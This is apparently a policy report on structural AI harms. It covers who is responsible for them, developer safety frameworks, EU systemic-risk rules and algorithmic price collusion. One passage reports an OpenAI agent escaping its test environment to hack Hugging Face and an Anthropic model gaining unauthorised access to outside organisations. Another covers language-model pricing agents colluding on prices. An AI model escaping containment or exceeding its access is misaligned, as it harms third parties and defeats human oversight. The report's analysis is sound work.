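The company might reply that its customers would not wait and would buy from a rival whose product still carried the 2 per cent risk. If 30 per cent of customers left and the risk was proportional to the number of customers, the tests would still prevent 3.5 million dollars of expected harm. They would stop being worth their cost only if more than 60 per cent left. Lost revenue is a poor excuse in itself, because most of it would go to the rival. The defence that "our competitors left us no choice" therefore depends on the share of customers who would have left, and a court or regulator can ask the company to support that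 figure.

A commenter on Krueger's post objected that the line between accident and negligence is always a little political, because drawing it requires judging what would have happened otherwise. This is a fair warning about any single verdict, but courts make such judgements in ordinary cases about cars, drugs and buildings. Calling a harm structural does not make these judgements harder unless the harm also has very many causes.

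### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. He criticised two common responses. Blaming whoever is at the top can punish leaders for decisions they had no part in, and blaming the whole organisation treats a clerk who objected the same as the director who gave the order.

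Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by asking whether their action or omission contributed to the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely. People can be excused if they could not have known what they were contributing to, or if they had no real alternative. But he rejected the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing, because then nobody would be responsible for anything that several people were willing to do. Each person's blame also does not shrink because others share it. Two people who each knowingly leave a gas tap open can both be fully to blame for the explosion.

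Boeing's case shows how hard it can be to hold people answerable. The company paid, but no individual was convicted over the crashes. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator, but prosecutors tried only one of them, and a jury acquitted him in 2022 after his lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat.

An organisation can also arrange its work so that nobody knows enough to be blamed. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the governance of Japan's nuclear industry encouraged people to overlook inconvenient safety problems while following formal procedures. If ignorance were always an excuse, an AI company could protect itself by not running tests that might give worrying results. Thompson later suggested making particular people responsible in advance for finding and correcting faults in how an organisation works,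 so that someone is answerable if nobody looks for them.

His account fits the inside of a company better than a race between companies. An agency or a company has someone with authority over all its staff, but only governments have authority over all the competing developers. Legislators who could have set a rule for all of them but did not are therefore among the many hands.

### How Google DeepMind defines structural risk

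Shah was later first author on Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for preventing severe harm from AI. A diagram in the plan describes structural risks as harms from interactions "where no single agent is at fault". Strictly speaking, several agents could still share the fault, but a hurried reader could easily take the phrase to mean that nobody is at fault, the impression Shah had warned about two years before.

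Shah and colleagues define structural risk in two ways. In their summary, as in *Risk Areas*, a harm is structural if no single change would have prevented it. A later chapter instead requires that no human or AI intends the harm, and that its cause extends over so long a period that people have, in principle, "plenty of time to counteract it". The first condition distinguishes structural risks from misuse and misalignment, and the second distinguishes them from mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm through a short series of outputs without knowing that it will.

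Neither condition implies that developers are blameless. Four of the five grades of fault involve no intention to harm, and three of those four still deserve blame. A developer who watches a harm build up for years also has less excuse for doing nothing, because they cannot claim to have been surprised.

Shah and colleagues leave structural problems to future work because the problems are complex, a single technical solution to most of them is unlikely, and people may need a wider political debate to decide what would count as a solution. But they suggest two ways technical research might help. Better alignment methods would make it easier to carry out whatever solutions people agree on, and would let governments require AI systems to follow rules that are hard to state precisely. Shah and colleagues also call for common standards, so that competition does not lead companies to neglect safety.

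The exclusion is reasonable in a plan for technical research and does not imply that the risks aren't real. The assumption about time is harder to defend. Shah and colleagues' examples of structural risk include dictatorships that AI surveillance makes more stable, and a society whose values stop changing because everyone consults the same assistant about moral questions. Either would take away much of people's ability to respond. Elsewhere in the plan, Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that AI could speed up its own development so much that people would have very little time to notice and react to problems.

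### What developers' safety frameworks cover

A company whose research plan leaves out structural risks might still address them elsewhere. The obvious place to look is its safety framework, which states what dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for misuse and for risks from AI that automates AI research or pursues the wrong goals. It mentions structural risks only as one way automated research could lead to severe harm. The misuse thresholds cover cyber attacks, biological and other weapons, and "harmful manipulation". The manipulation threshold comes closest to covering a societal harm, but Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as an exploratory measure of whether people could misuse a model to systematically change beliefs and behaviour. If a company's assistant made millions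 of users dependent because dependence was profitable, nobody would have misused it in this sense. For risks outside the framework, Google refers to its other responsibility practices.

Google may also judge that releasing a model adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. That judgement can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result. If ten companies each consider their own release harmless because nine others offer the same capability, all ten can release without any of them accepting responsibility for the danger.

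Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states the structural problem more openly. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did, and this included a commitment to pause development, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The third version of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the unconditional commitment because of what Anthropic calls a "collective action problem", in which the least careful companies would set the pace if one developer stopped to add safety measures while others went ahead. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations alone.

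Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he thought it better to say so openly than to break them silently. Anthropic is right that the danger to the public depends on every developer. But its argument also depends on the company that pauses being more careful than the ones that continue, and every company in a race can believe that about itself. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic still wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

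Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up research enough to upset the global balance of power, which is a structural harm by most definitions. Anthropic leaves other social effects to its usage rules and its research on societal impacts, so the policy has no thresholds that would trigger a response to them.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a stricter filter. It requires that a risk be "net new" and gives priority to harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow harm therefore qualifies only if someone can show that it would be impossible to repair. This is one of the hardest things to establish about gradual disempowerment, and waiting for proof could mean missing the chance to repair the harm.

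The three companies' frameworks therefore share a gap. The companies do other work on social effects, and a company may study dependence or job losses carefully and publish what it finds, but an outsider cannot point to a result that would oblige it to change its product. The frameworks can still help hold companies to account. Anthropic cannot later claim it was unaware of the competitive pressure, and it has made promises that outsiders can check, including to publish risk reports, undergo outside review and support regulation that covers all leading developers.

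### Whether slow harms can wait

Leaving slow harms until they appear may be a sensible choice of priorities, as Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People need to prepare now for an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup, because by the time either became apparent, it might be too late to respond. Gradual disempowerment would develop slowly enough for people to understand it much better as it happened, with more capable AI to help them. The worse it became, the more reason everyone would have to stop it. Davidson concludes that most work on it can be postponed.

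Past cases give some support to both sides. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed two years later to cut production. Climate change is also slow, but emissions have risen for most of the decades in which scientists have warned governments about it. A few companies made most of the chlorofluorocarbons and could develop substitutes, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels. Davidson expects AI to be more like the ozone case, because only a few companies and countries lead its development.

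A co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper doubted that small numbers would be enough to secure cooperation. Companies or governments that would all gain from cooperating still have to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously fair way to do so. David Duvenaud, another co-author, drew a comparison with the Industrial Revolution in an interview with Robert Wiblin. English aristocrats began with the land and the political connections, and they could see what was happening, but most of the new wealth went to other people. The comparison is imperfect, since some aristocrats did well out of coal and canals, and the class stayed rich for a long time. But it shows that people can have plenty of warning and start with plenty of power, and still lose their position.

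Ozone loss did not make governments less able to ban the chemicals that caused it, but gradual disempowerment would weaken people's ability to respond to it. Suppose that citizens' influence over their government starts at 100 and falls by 5 per cent a year, and that they need at least 60 to pass a law protecting it. They have a little under ten years to pass the law. If the harm becomes obvious in year six and the law takes two years to pass, they succeed. If it becomes obvious in year eight and the law takes three years, they are too late, even though they saw the harm coming and agreed on what to do.

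Davidson could answer that the figures are based on the decline he disputes, and that influence might hold steady or recover. Anyone who expects it to fall therefore has to give reasons, such as those in the chain from wages to tax revenue. But the example shows that some of the work should not wait, even if Davidson is right about the rest. Researchers can collect data now on conditions before AI became widespread, and legislators can draft a law years before they need to pass it. Both steps take few resources and shorten the delay between noticing a harm and acting on it.

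Postponing the work also creates duties for developers. A company that argues that people will respond in time should help them notice problems by giving researchers access to evidence about how people use its products. Withholding that evidence would make its argument false. The company should also avoid weakening people's ability to respond, for example by lobbying against the power to order a recall.

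### Dividing duties link by link

An investigator can take each link in the mechanism and ask who knew about it, who could have changed it, and what they would have had to give up to do so, instead of asking whether the harm was the developer's fault or the system's. This method combines the legal test, Thompson's account and the arguments about competition. The table applies it to an invented case in which a benefits office can no longer decide claims when its AI system fails.

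| Link | Who knew or should have known | Who could have changed it | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer sells a system without testing whether human reviewers catch its errors. | The developer, because researchers have published warnings about weak oversight. | The developer alone, or the office by demanding the test before buying. | A few weeks of trials, and perhaps a sale lost to a faster rival. |
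| Managers allow reviewers two minutes for each claim. | The managers, from their own records, and the reviewers. | The managers, within their budget. | Slower payments or more staff. |
| The office stops training people to decide claims without AI. | The head of the office, who should have asked how staff would cope with a failure. | The head of the office. | Training, and a yearly exercise without the system. |
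| The government cuts the office's budget in expectation of savings from AI, and no law requires a fallback. | Ministers and legislators, once auditors had reported the problem. | Only the government and the legislature. | Public money and time to pass a law. |

Several people can be responsible for the same failure, to different degrees. The reviewers knew that two minutes was too short but had little power to change it, so it was fair to expect them only to report the problem. The head of the office could easily have prevented the failure and was negligent in not asking. If the developer's staff had warned that reviewers would miss errors, selling the system untested was probably reckless. The government's failure to require a fallback does not reduce the developer's fault, because the developer could have run the trials without waiting for a law.

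The hardest cases are those where a developer knew about the danger but could not have removed it alone at a reasonable cost. Its duty changes but does not disappear. It can still disclose what it knows, support a rule that would also bind its competitors, and refrain from lobbying against one. It can also make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to take a precaution once its competitors do. Anthropic's policy includes some such commitments.

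Conditional commitments also help test the excuse. Competition law may limit what rivals can agree among themselves, but a company can usually publish its own conditions. Suppose the developer in the table says it would have run the trials if other companies had done so. It loses almost nothing by publicly promising to run them if the others do, since the promise has no effect until then. If it refuses, competition was probably not its only reason for skipping the trials.

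## Turning the category into enforceable rules

A company can withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did, but a law also binds companies that would rather not take part. Two European Union laws turn the broad category of "systemic risk" into enforceable rules. The Digital Services Act of 2022 covers very large online platforms and search engines, and the AI Act of 2024 covers AI. The term overlaps with structural risk but has a narrower meaning in the AI Act.

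The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Under Article 55, companies whose models pose systemic risk have to assess and reduce that risk. The definition of systemic risk therefore determines what they must look for.

### The four conditions in Article 3(65)

Article 3(65) makes a risk systemic if it meets four conditions:

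- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact comes from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
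- It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and the people who use their products.

The phrase "society as a whole" could include almost any structural harm, so the other conditions narrow the category. For example, junior hiring fell at companies that adopted GitHub Copilot. Even if that fall spread to the whole economy, a regulator would find it hard to call the risk specific to the most advanced models, because Copilot in 2023 ran on models that are now far behind the best.

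Lawyers have criticised the wording. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, who finds the wording ambiguous because "high-impact" describes the capabilities and "significant impact" describes the effect on the market. Readers can therefore disagree about where the risk comes from and how far it has to reach. According to the summary, a company could admit that a risk is significant but deny that it is systemic.

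*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, by Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, discusses three possible readings of the word "specific". If it refers to a kind of risk, such as help with cyber attacks, hardly anything qualifies, because older models pose the same kinds of risk. If it refers only to abilities that advanced models happen to have, such as writing text, nearly everything qualifies. The three authors would prefer a more open rule but think the law supports a middle reading, under which a risk counts if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.

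Under the middle reading, whether a risk is systemic depends on how much the newest model increases it. Suppose a hiring tool built on an old model wrongly rejects 300 of every 10,000 qualified applicants because of their ethnicity, and a tool built on the newest model does the same. The increase is zero, so the risk is not systemic, however many people miss out on jobs. But if the newest model raises an amateur hacker's chance of success from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, the risk qualifies. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be "net new" has a similar effect. The middle reading also means that a model can legally stop posing systemic risk because a competitor releases a better one, even if people keep using the old model in the same way.

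The condition about the EU market is also a problem because discrimination and false information can do serious harm that hardly appears in economic figures. Hacker and colleagues would rather delete the condition, but they also suggest treating fundamental rights as part of the legal order that makes up the market.

Khutsishvili (2025) argues in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* that the Act treats systemic risk mainly as a technical property of models and overlooks the places where people use them and the institutions that supervise that use. This is a strong objection for structural harm, since two countries could use the same model and only one of them might end up with officials who approve whatever it recommends. Her criticism goes a little too far, because the Act's preamble also lists release strategies and conditions of misuse among the influences on systemic risk. But a company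 can test its model much more easily than it can test a country's institutions, so in practice the law will tend to produce technical tests.

### Computing power as a stand-in for risk

Officials also need to know which companies have the duty. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, to train it. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure based on other criteria, including the number of users.

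Hacker and colleagues argue that the threshold may miss a small model that hospitals or power companies rely on and include a huge one that few people use. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. If a company needs 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train a model this year and a better method halves that next year, it can train an equally capable model with 6 × 10^24 and fall below the threshold.

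The threshold is still useful in a way that a definition isn't, because a developer can estimate its computing use before training begins and an official can check the estimate without predicting what society will look like in ten years. Arizona's rule for self-driving cars was easy to apply for the same reason, but it missed the car that killed someone. Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may limit a duty to the largest developers, to spare small companies or make the rule clear. They want the Act to present this openly as a choice about whom to regulate, instead of implying that only the most advanced models can cause systemic harm.

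### How the Code of Practice narrowed the list

The Act leaves the details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code have a recognised way to show they comply with the law. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336.

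The first draft, from November 2024, listed six kinds of systemic risk: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The third draft, from March 2025, required companies to assess only four: cyber attacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider, along with other threats to fundamental rights and to society.

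The drafters' general principles partly explain the change. They wanted commitments to be proportionate, with no excessively burdensome measures, and specific enough for companies to know how to meet them. The *Third Draft* also had companies select the risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". Its preamble added that companies still had to deal with systemic risks that no measure in the Code addressed. This preserved the legal duty but would have left companies with little guidance on how to carry it out.

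Later that month, eight of the people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They included Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for national governments. The members of parliament among them came from four party groups. They said they had never intended the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy to be voluntary. They argued that the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with which risks the makers of those models must assess, and that once a model is covered because of its capabilities or reach, its maker should have to assess every systemic risk it poses. Their examples included a leading company adopting extreme political positions or making election interference easier, and they urged Virkkunen to reject any code that left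 such risks out.

The Act's preamble supports the negotiators, since it mentions discrimination, disinformation and damage to democratic processes, but its definition of systemic risk supports the drafters, because it covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The negotiators had agreed to both texts, so the dispute comes partly from a compromise they left unresolved.

Companies complained of the opposite problem. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to postpone central parts of the Act for two years because its rules were unclear and overlapped with others. Meta refused to sign the Code, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Neither complaint was only about systemic risk, but a long, open-ended list of risks adds to the uncertainty. A company can hardly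 estimate the cost of testing for every harm to society, though it can estimate the cost of testing whether a model helps someone make a weapon.

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, and it requires companies to assess the same four risks. Hacker and colleagues explain that, to identify other risks, a company starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then checks each possible risk against the conditions in Article 3(65) and further characteristics, such as how fast a harm spreads, whether it compounds and how hard it is to reverse.

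Companies must therefore consider these risks, but they treat one as systemic only if they conclude that it is. This is better than the third draft, because a company that skips the procedure breaks its commitments. But the company that would pay for the extra work also makes the first judgement about whether it is necessary. Gradual disempowerment would fit the criteria for compounding and reversibility well and the criterion for speed badly, so a company could argue either way. The compulsory loss-of-control category does not settle the matter, because it concerns people losing the ability to direct or shut down a model, and an obedient model could still leave most citizens without influence.

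### The Digital Services Act's list

The Digital Services Act has no definition of systemic risk. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 34 lists four categories that they must assess:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being.

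Hacker and colleagues report criticism that leaving a definition out of this law gives officials flexibility but also invites political pressure and bargaining with companies. They still consider it the better of the two laws because its categories do not depend on which platform is the most advanced. The Commission has acted on the law despite its breadth.

The most instructive case is TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points, exchangeable for vouchers, for watching videos. TikTok launched it in France and Spain without first assessing whether the rewards would be addictive. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU. Addiction to an app is a slow, diffuse harm that is hard to attribute to one product, but the Commission only had to ask for the assessment TikTok should have made before the launch,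 not prove that anyone had become addicted.

Judging the quality of an assessment takes longer. The platforms published their first reports in November 2024, and civil society groups complained that the reports contained little data and paid too little attention to the platforms' own design. In July 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that the online marketplace Temu had relied on general information about its industry instead of studying its own site. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed how design features such as endless scrolling could harm users' well-being.

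In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the law, 120 million euros against X, for its misleading "verified" badges, its poor archive of advertisements and its obstruction of researchers who wanted data. The fine was not for failing to assess systemic risk, but access to data bears on that duty indirectly, because outsiders need it to check a platform's assessment of itself.

The Commission has used the same law for generative AI. In March 2024, it asked eight services, including Google Search, TikTok and X, how they were reducing the risks from generative AI before elections, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information on generative AI and targeted advertising*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a formal investigation into X in January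 2026, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material from X's AI tool Grok appeared on the platform. Grok could make the images and X could spread them, so assessing either one alone would have underestimated the harm. The AI Act's preamble nevertheless presumes that a large platform complying with the Digital Services Act has met its AI Act duties, unless significant new risks emerge.

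### Three harms under both laws

Hacker and colleagues test the two laws on discrimination, hallucination (an AI system stating falsehoods as fact) and environmental damage. The table lists their conclusions alongside the Code's treatment of each harm.

| Harm | Digital Services Act | AI Act definition | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Article 34 refers to it expressly. | It probably qualifies, although the evidence that advanced models are worse is mixed. | Companies must consider it but need not treat it as systemic. |
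| Hallucination | The law applies when a very large platform or search engine builds in the AI. | It qualifies doubtfully, because newer models hallucinate less often. | It appears among the model tendencies that companies must consider. |
| Environmental damage | The law applies only by interpretation, through health and fundamental rights. | It qualifies in their view, because advanced models use far more energy and water. | Companies must consider it but need not treat it as systemic. |

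Hallucination best shows how the word "specific" works. In one study that the paper cites, GPT-3.5 hallucinated in 40 per cent of cases and the newer GPT-4 in 29 per cent. The newer model could still do more harm, because people may be more likely to believe a better-written falsehood. Suppose an old model gives ten false answers in every 100 and readers act on three of them, while a new model gives five and readers act on four. The new model makes half as many errors but does more harm. A company could use the error rate to argue that the risk is falling, and a regulator would need evidence about how readers respond to counter that argument.

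The conclusion on environmental damage relies on a more generous reading of the law than the text requires. Article 3(65) refers to capabilities, but energy use rises with a model's size and the time it spends on each answer. A more efficient model could have the same capabilities and do much less damage, so a company could argue that the risk is specific to how it builds and runs its models.

Hacker and colleagues also propose their own criteria for systemic risk: the scale of the harm, its collective character, how hard it is to reverse, and connections that let it cascade. The criteria exclude some cases, such as an isolated one in which ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. But all three examples qualify, which invites the original complaint that the category is too broad. The criteria would be more convincing if Hacker and colleagues had also applied them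 to a large harm that turned out not to be systemic.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of the large-scale harms that companies must address. It lists the Code's four compulsory risks and adds threats to fundamental rights, so its public description of the duty is broader than the Code's compulsory list.

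The European Commission can demand information, test a model itself, require companies to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or recalled. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. It prefers to begin with technical discussions and use these powers where discussions are not enough.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies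 about copyright. The topics she described did not include discrimination, dependence on AI or damage to democratic debate, although the detailed questions may go further than her summary.

Much of the attention since then has gone to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 9 October the European Commission held a special meeting of its independent scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their safety practices.

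Bloomberg then reported that formal investigations could open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Act exempts research before a model goes on sale, and lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) doubt that the Act covers tests at all. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

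Analysts in 2019 would have called both incidents accidents. Each has a date, a model, a victim and a company to question, so it is a natural starting point for a new regulator. The regulator's capacity also matters, because slow harms take more staff to investigate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by the think tank Pour Demain that the office's planned staffing and budget look inadequate, and a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

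The Code does more for accountability inside companies. Its eighth commitment requires a company to name who oversees systemic risk, who owns each risk, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it independently. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and includes a detailed checklist for putting it into practice. The commitment resembles Thompson's idea of assigning responsibility in advance, and it leaves managers less room to say afterwards that looking for a risk was somebody else's job. But it covers only the risks that the company has identified as systemic.

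### Vague, costly or the wrong party

Drafters may have moved the diffuse risks off the compulsory list because those risks are vague, because regulating them is politically difficult, or because model developers shouldn't be the ones responsible for them. These explanations have different implications, so each is worth checking against the record.

Vagueness is the weakest explanation for why some risks were left off the compulsory list. European courts have decided discrimination cases for decades, statisticians know how to measure unequal treatment, and data centres' electricity use is metered. Loss of control over AI is much harder to define and measure, yet it stayed on the list. Vagueness may explain why a general loss of public trust was left off, but it cannot explain why discrimination was. The Digital Services Act also shows that legislators can impose and enforce a duty to assess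 broad categories of risk.

Politics is a plausible reason why only four risks stayed compulsory, but this is hard to prove. Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension during the drafting over whether to concentrate on extreme risks, and mention that companies would find the costs of a broader duty hard to calculate. The four risks are close to the ones that leading companies already tested for under their voluntary frameworks. To assess a model's effect on democracy, a company or an official would have to judge which political influence is harmful, and either would attract accusations of censorship. But independent experts might have chosen the same four risks because tests for them already existed, so the overlap is weak evidence for either explanation.

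The argument about the wrong party is best supported, at least in part, in the case of discrimination. An employer knows who applied for a job and why it rejected them, while the developer of the underlying model usually does not. The AI Act accordingly requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using them. But this duty applies only from 2 December 2027, and mostly to public bodies, providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers. A private company that screens job applicants need not make this assessment, though it has other duties under the Act and must obey discrimination law.

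Employers also cannot find every problem themselves. Suppose a model reduces the chance that minority applicants reach the shortlist from 30 per cent to 25 per cent, and 1,000 employers each use it on 20 such applicants. Each employer would expect to shortlist five of them instead of six, which could easily be due to chance, but across all the employers 1,000 fewer minority applicants would be shortlisted. The developer could detect the pattern by running thousands of matched applications through the model, so it should run that test, while employers should decide how much weight to give the model's ranking. The developer is even more clearly the right party to address hallucination, since it controls how often the model makes things up.

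Slow institutional harms are hard to assign to either party. If 20 models each contribute a twentieth of a decline in citizens' influence, every developer can truthfully report that its own contribution is small. Financial regulators met a similar problem in the 2008 crisis, when banks that looked sound individually were dangerous together. The EU responded by creating the European Systemic Risk Board to watch the financial system as a whole. The AI Act gives the AI Office some of the information it would need for such a role, but Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by reference to the capabilities of models, and the Act requires each company to assess risk separately.

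A workable rule against a diffuse harm therefore has to divide duties among several parties, as the table on the failed benefits office divided blame. It could require the developer to publish how many planted errors reviewers caught in trials of its system, and the office to show in a yearly exercise that it can decide claims without the system. A national auditor could compare results across offices. Like the Commission in the TikTok Lite case, the auditor could act as soon as a trial or an exercise was missing, without first proving that officials had lost their judgement.

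Rules of this kind can produce paperwork that nobody acts on, which some critics also expect from the AI Act's duties. Requiring a specific result reduces that danger. For example, a rule could say that if reviewers catch fewer than 80 per cent of planted errors, the office must suspend the system until they reach that rate. Legislators can also ban a practice without requiring an assessment when they are sure it is harmful. The EU did this for one threat to fundamental rights after the Grok scandal. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

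## One claim taken through every step: pricing algorithms

Pricing software is a harder case for legislators than sexual deepfakes, because a seller can have good reasons to use it and the harm may appear only once competitors use it too. The claim is that sellers who each adopt such software may end up charging more, without any agreement, malfunction or malicious use. Economists have studied this in simulations and real markets, so there is enough evidence to take the claim through all seven questions.

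Here, "structural" refers to a specific threat, so nobody has to decide which other risks count as structural. The table states the claim for a town with two petrol stations, in the same six parts as the earlier tax revenue example.

| Part of the claim | Pricing software in a town with two petrol stations |
|---|---|
| Driver | Each owner buys software that promises higher profits. |
| Channel | The software watches the rival's price and quickly matches any cut, so cutting the price wins few customers. |
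| Institution affected | Competition between local sellers. |
| Harm | Drivers pay more for the same petrol. |
| What keeps it going | Both owners earn more, so neither has a reason to remove the software. |
| Countervailing forces | Drivers who compare prices, new stations, an owner who undercuts anyway, and competition authorities. |

Some of these forces may be weaker than they look. Since 2013 German petrol stations have had to report price changes almost immediately, and apps use the data to show drivers the cheapest station nearby. But each station's software can use the same data to see what its rival is charging, so a rule meant to help drivers may also help stations avoid competing. New sellers can undercut existing ones, but opening a petrol station takes much longer than opening an online shop.

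### What simulated sellers do

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues published the simulation that made the claim prominent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe and repeat the experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). Two simulated firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and each firm chooses one of 15 prices in each round. Each uses Q-learning, a method in which a program tries prices, keeps a score of how well each one pays off after each combination of previous prices, and gradually stops experimenting. Under ordinary competition both firms would charge about 1.47, while a single owner of both would charge about 1.93.

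Across 1,024 pairs of programs, the average price settled at about 1.78, two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The firms' margin over cost was almost two thirds larger than under competition. Another replication, *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), confirmed the original result.

The dispute is over why prices stay high. Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other program cut its price too, and then both returned to the high level. This looked like a cartel punishing a cheat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same response, but they also tried forcing one program to raise its price. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other program again responded with a cut. In 914 pairs, prices would have returned to their usual pattern after any disturbance. The price cut that follows undercutting therefore does not show that the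 programs had learned to deter it.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best strategy against each pricing program once it had stopped learning, and using it raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. If fear of retaliation had kept prices high, no seller could have gained by undercutting. The simulated firms kept their prices high because they had never tried the better strategy. An owner with better software could break the pattern of high prices, at least until the rival's software adapted, so one of the countervailing forces in the table is stronger than the original study suggested.

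High prices also depended on the programs having trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from separate runs, with learning switched off, prices fell from two thirds of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices to about an eighth. When Calvano and colleagues tried new pairings with learning left on, profits also fell sharply, but partly recovered after tens of thousands of rounds.

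Other learning methods often compete normally. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven methods in all 28 possible pairings, in a market where the products were identical and the cheaper seller won every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings ended close to the competitive price. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that newer programs based on neural networks learned to collude faster than Q-learning in some runs. A claim about "pricing algorithms" in general is therefore too broad, and it has to specify the kind of software.

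### Language models as price setters

Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, so sceptics doubted that real firms would use it. Language models come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds, in a market modelled on Calvano's. In each round, each model received its own sales and profits and both firms' prices for up to the last 100 rounds. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The models could communicate only through their prices.

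The researchers compared two instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both, but much higher under the first, where combined profits were close to a monopolist's. When asked, models given the first instruction also answered that lower prices sell more, so a lack of that information does not explain the difference.

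Fish and colleagues then investigated the models' reasoning by returning a simulation to an early round, replacing the model's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and letting the simulation continue. Prices rose substantially. This is stronger evidence than the models' own explanations because the researchers changed the text and observed what happened. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the main result also holds for GPT-5.2.

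Bichler and colleagues show how much prices depend on the way a seller sets up the model. Models that chose one price each round after reading the full price history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high even when the products were identical. Models that worked from a summary and set a range of prices with probabilities every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. A regulator who read only the instructions would therefore miss part of the cause of high prices.

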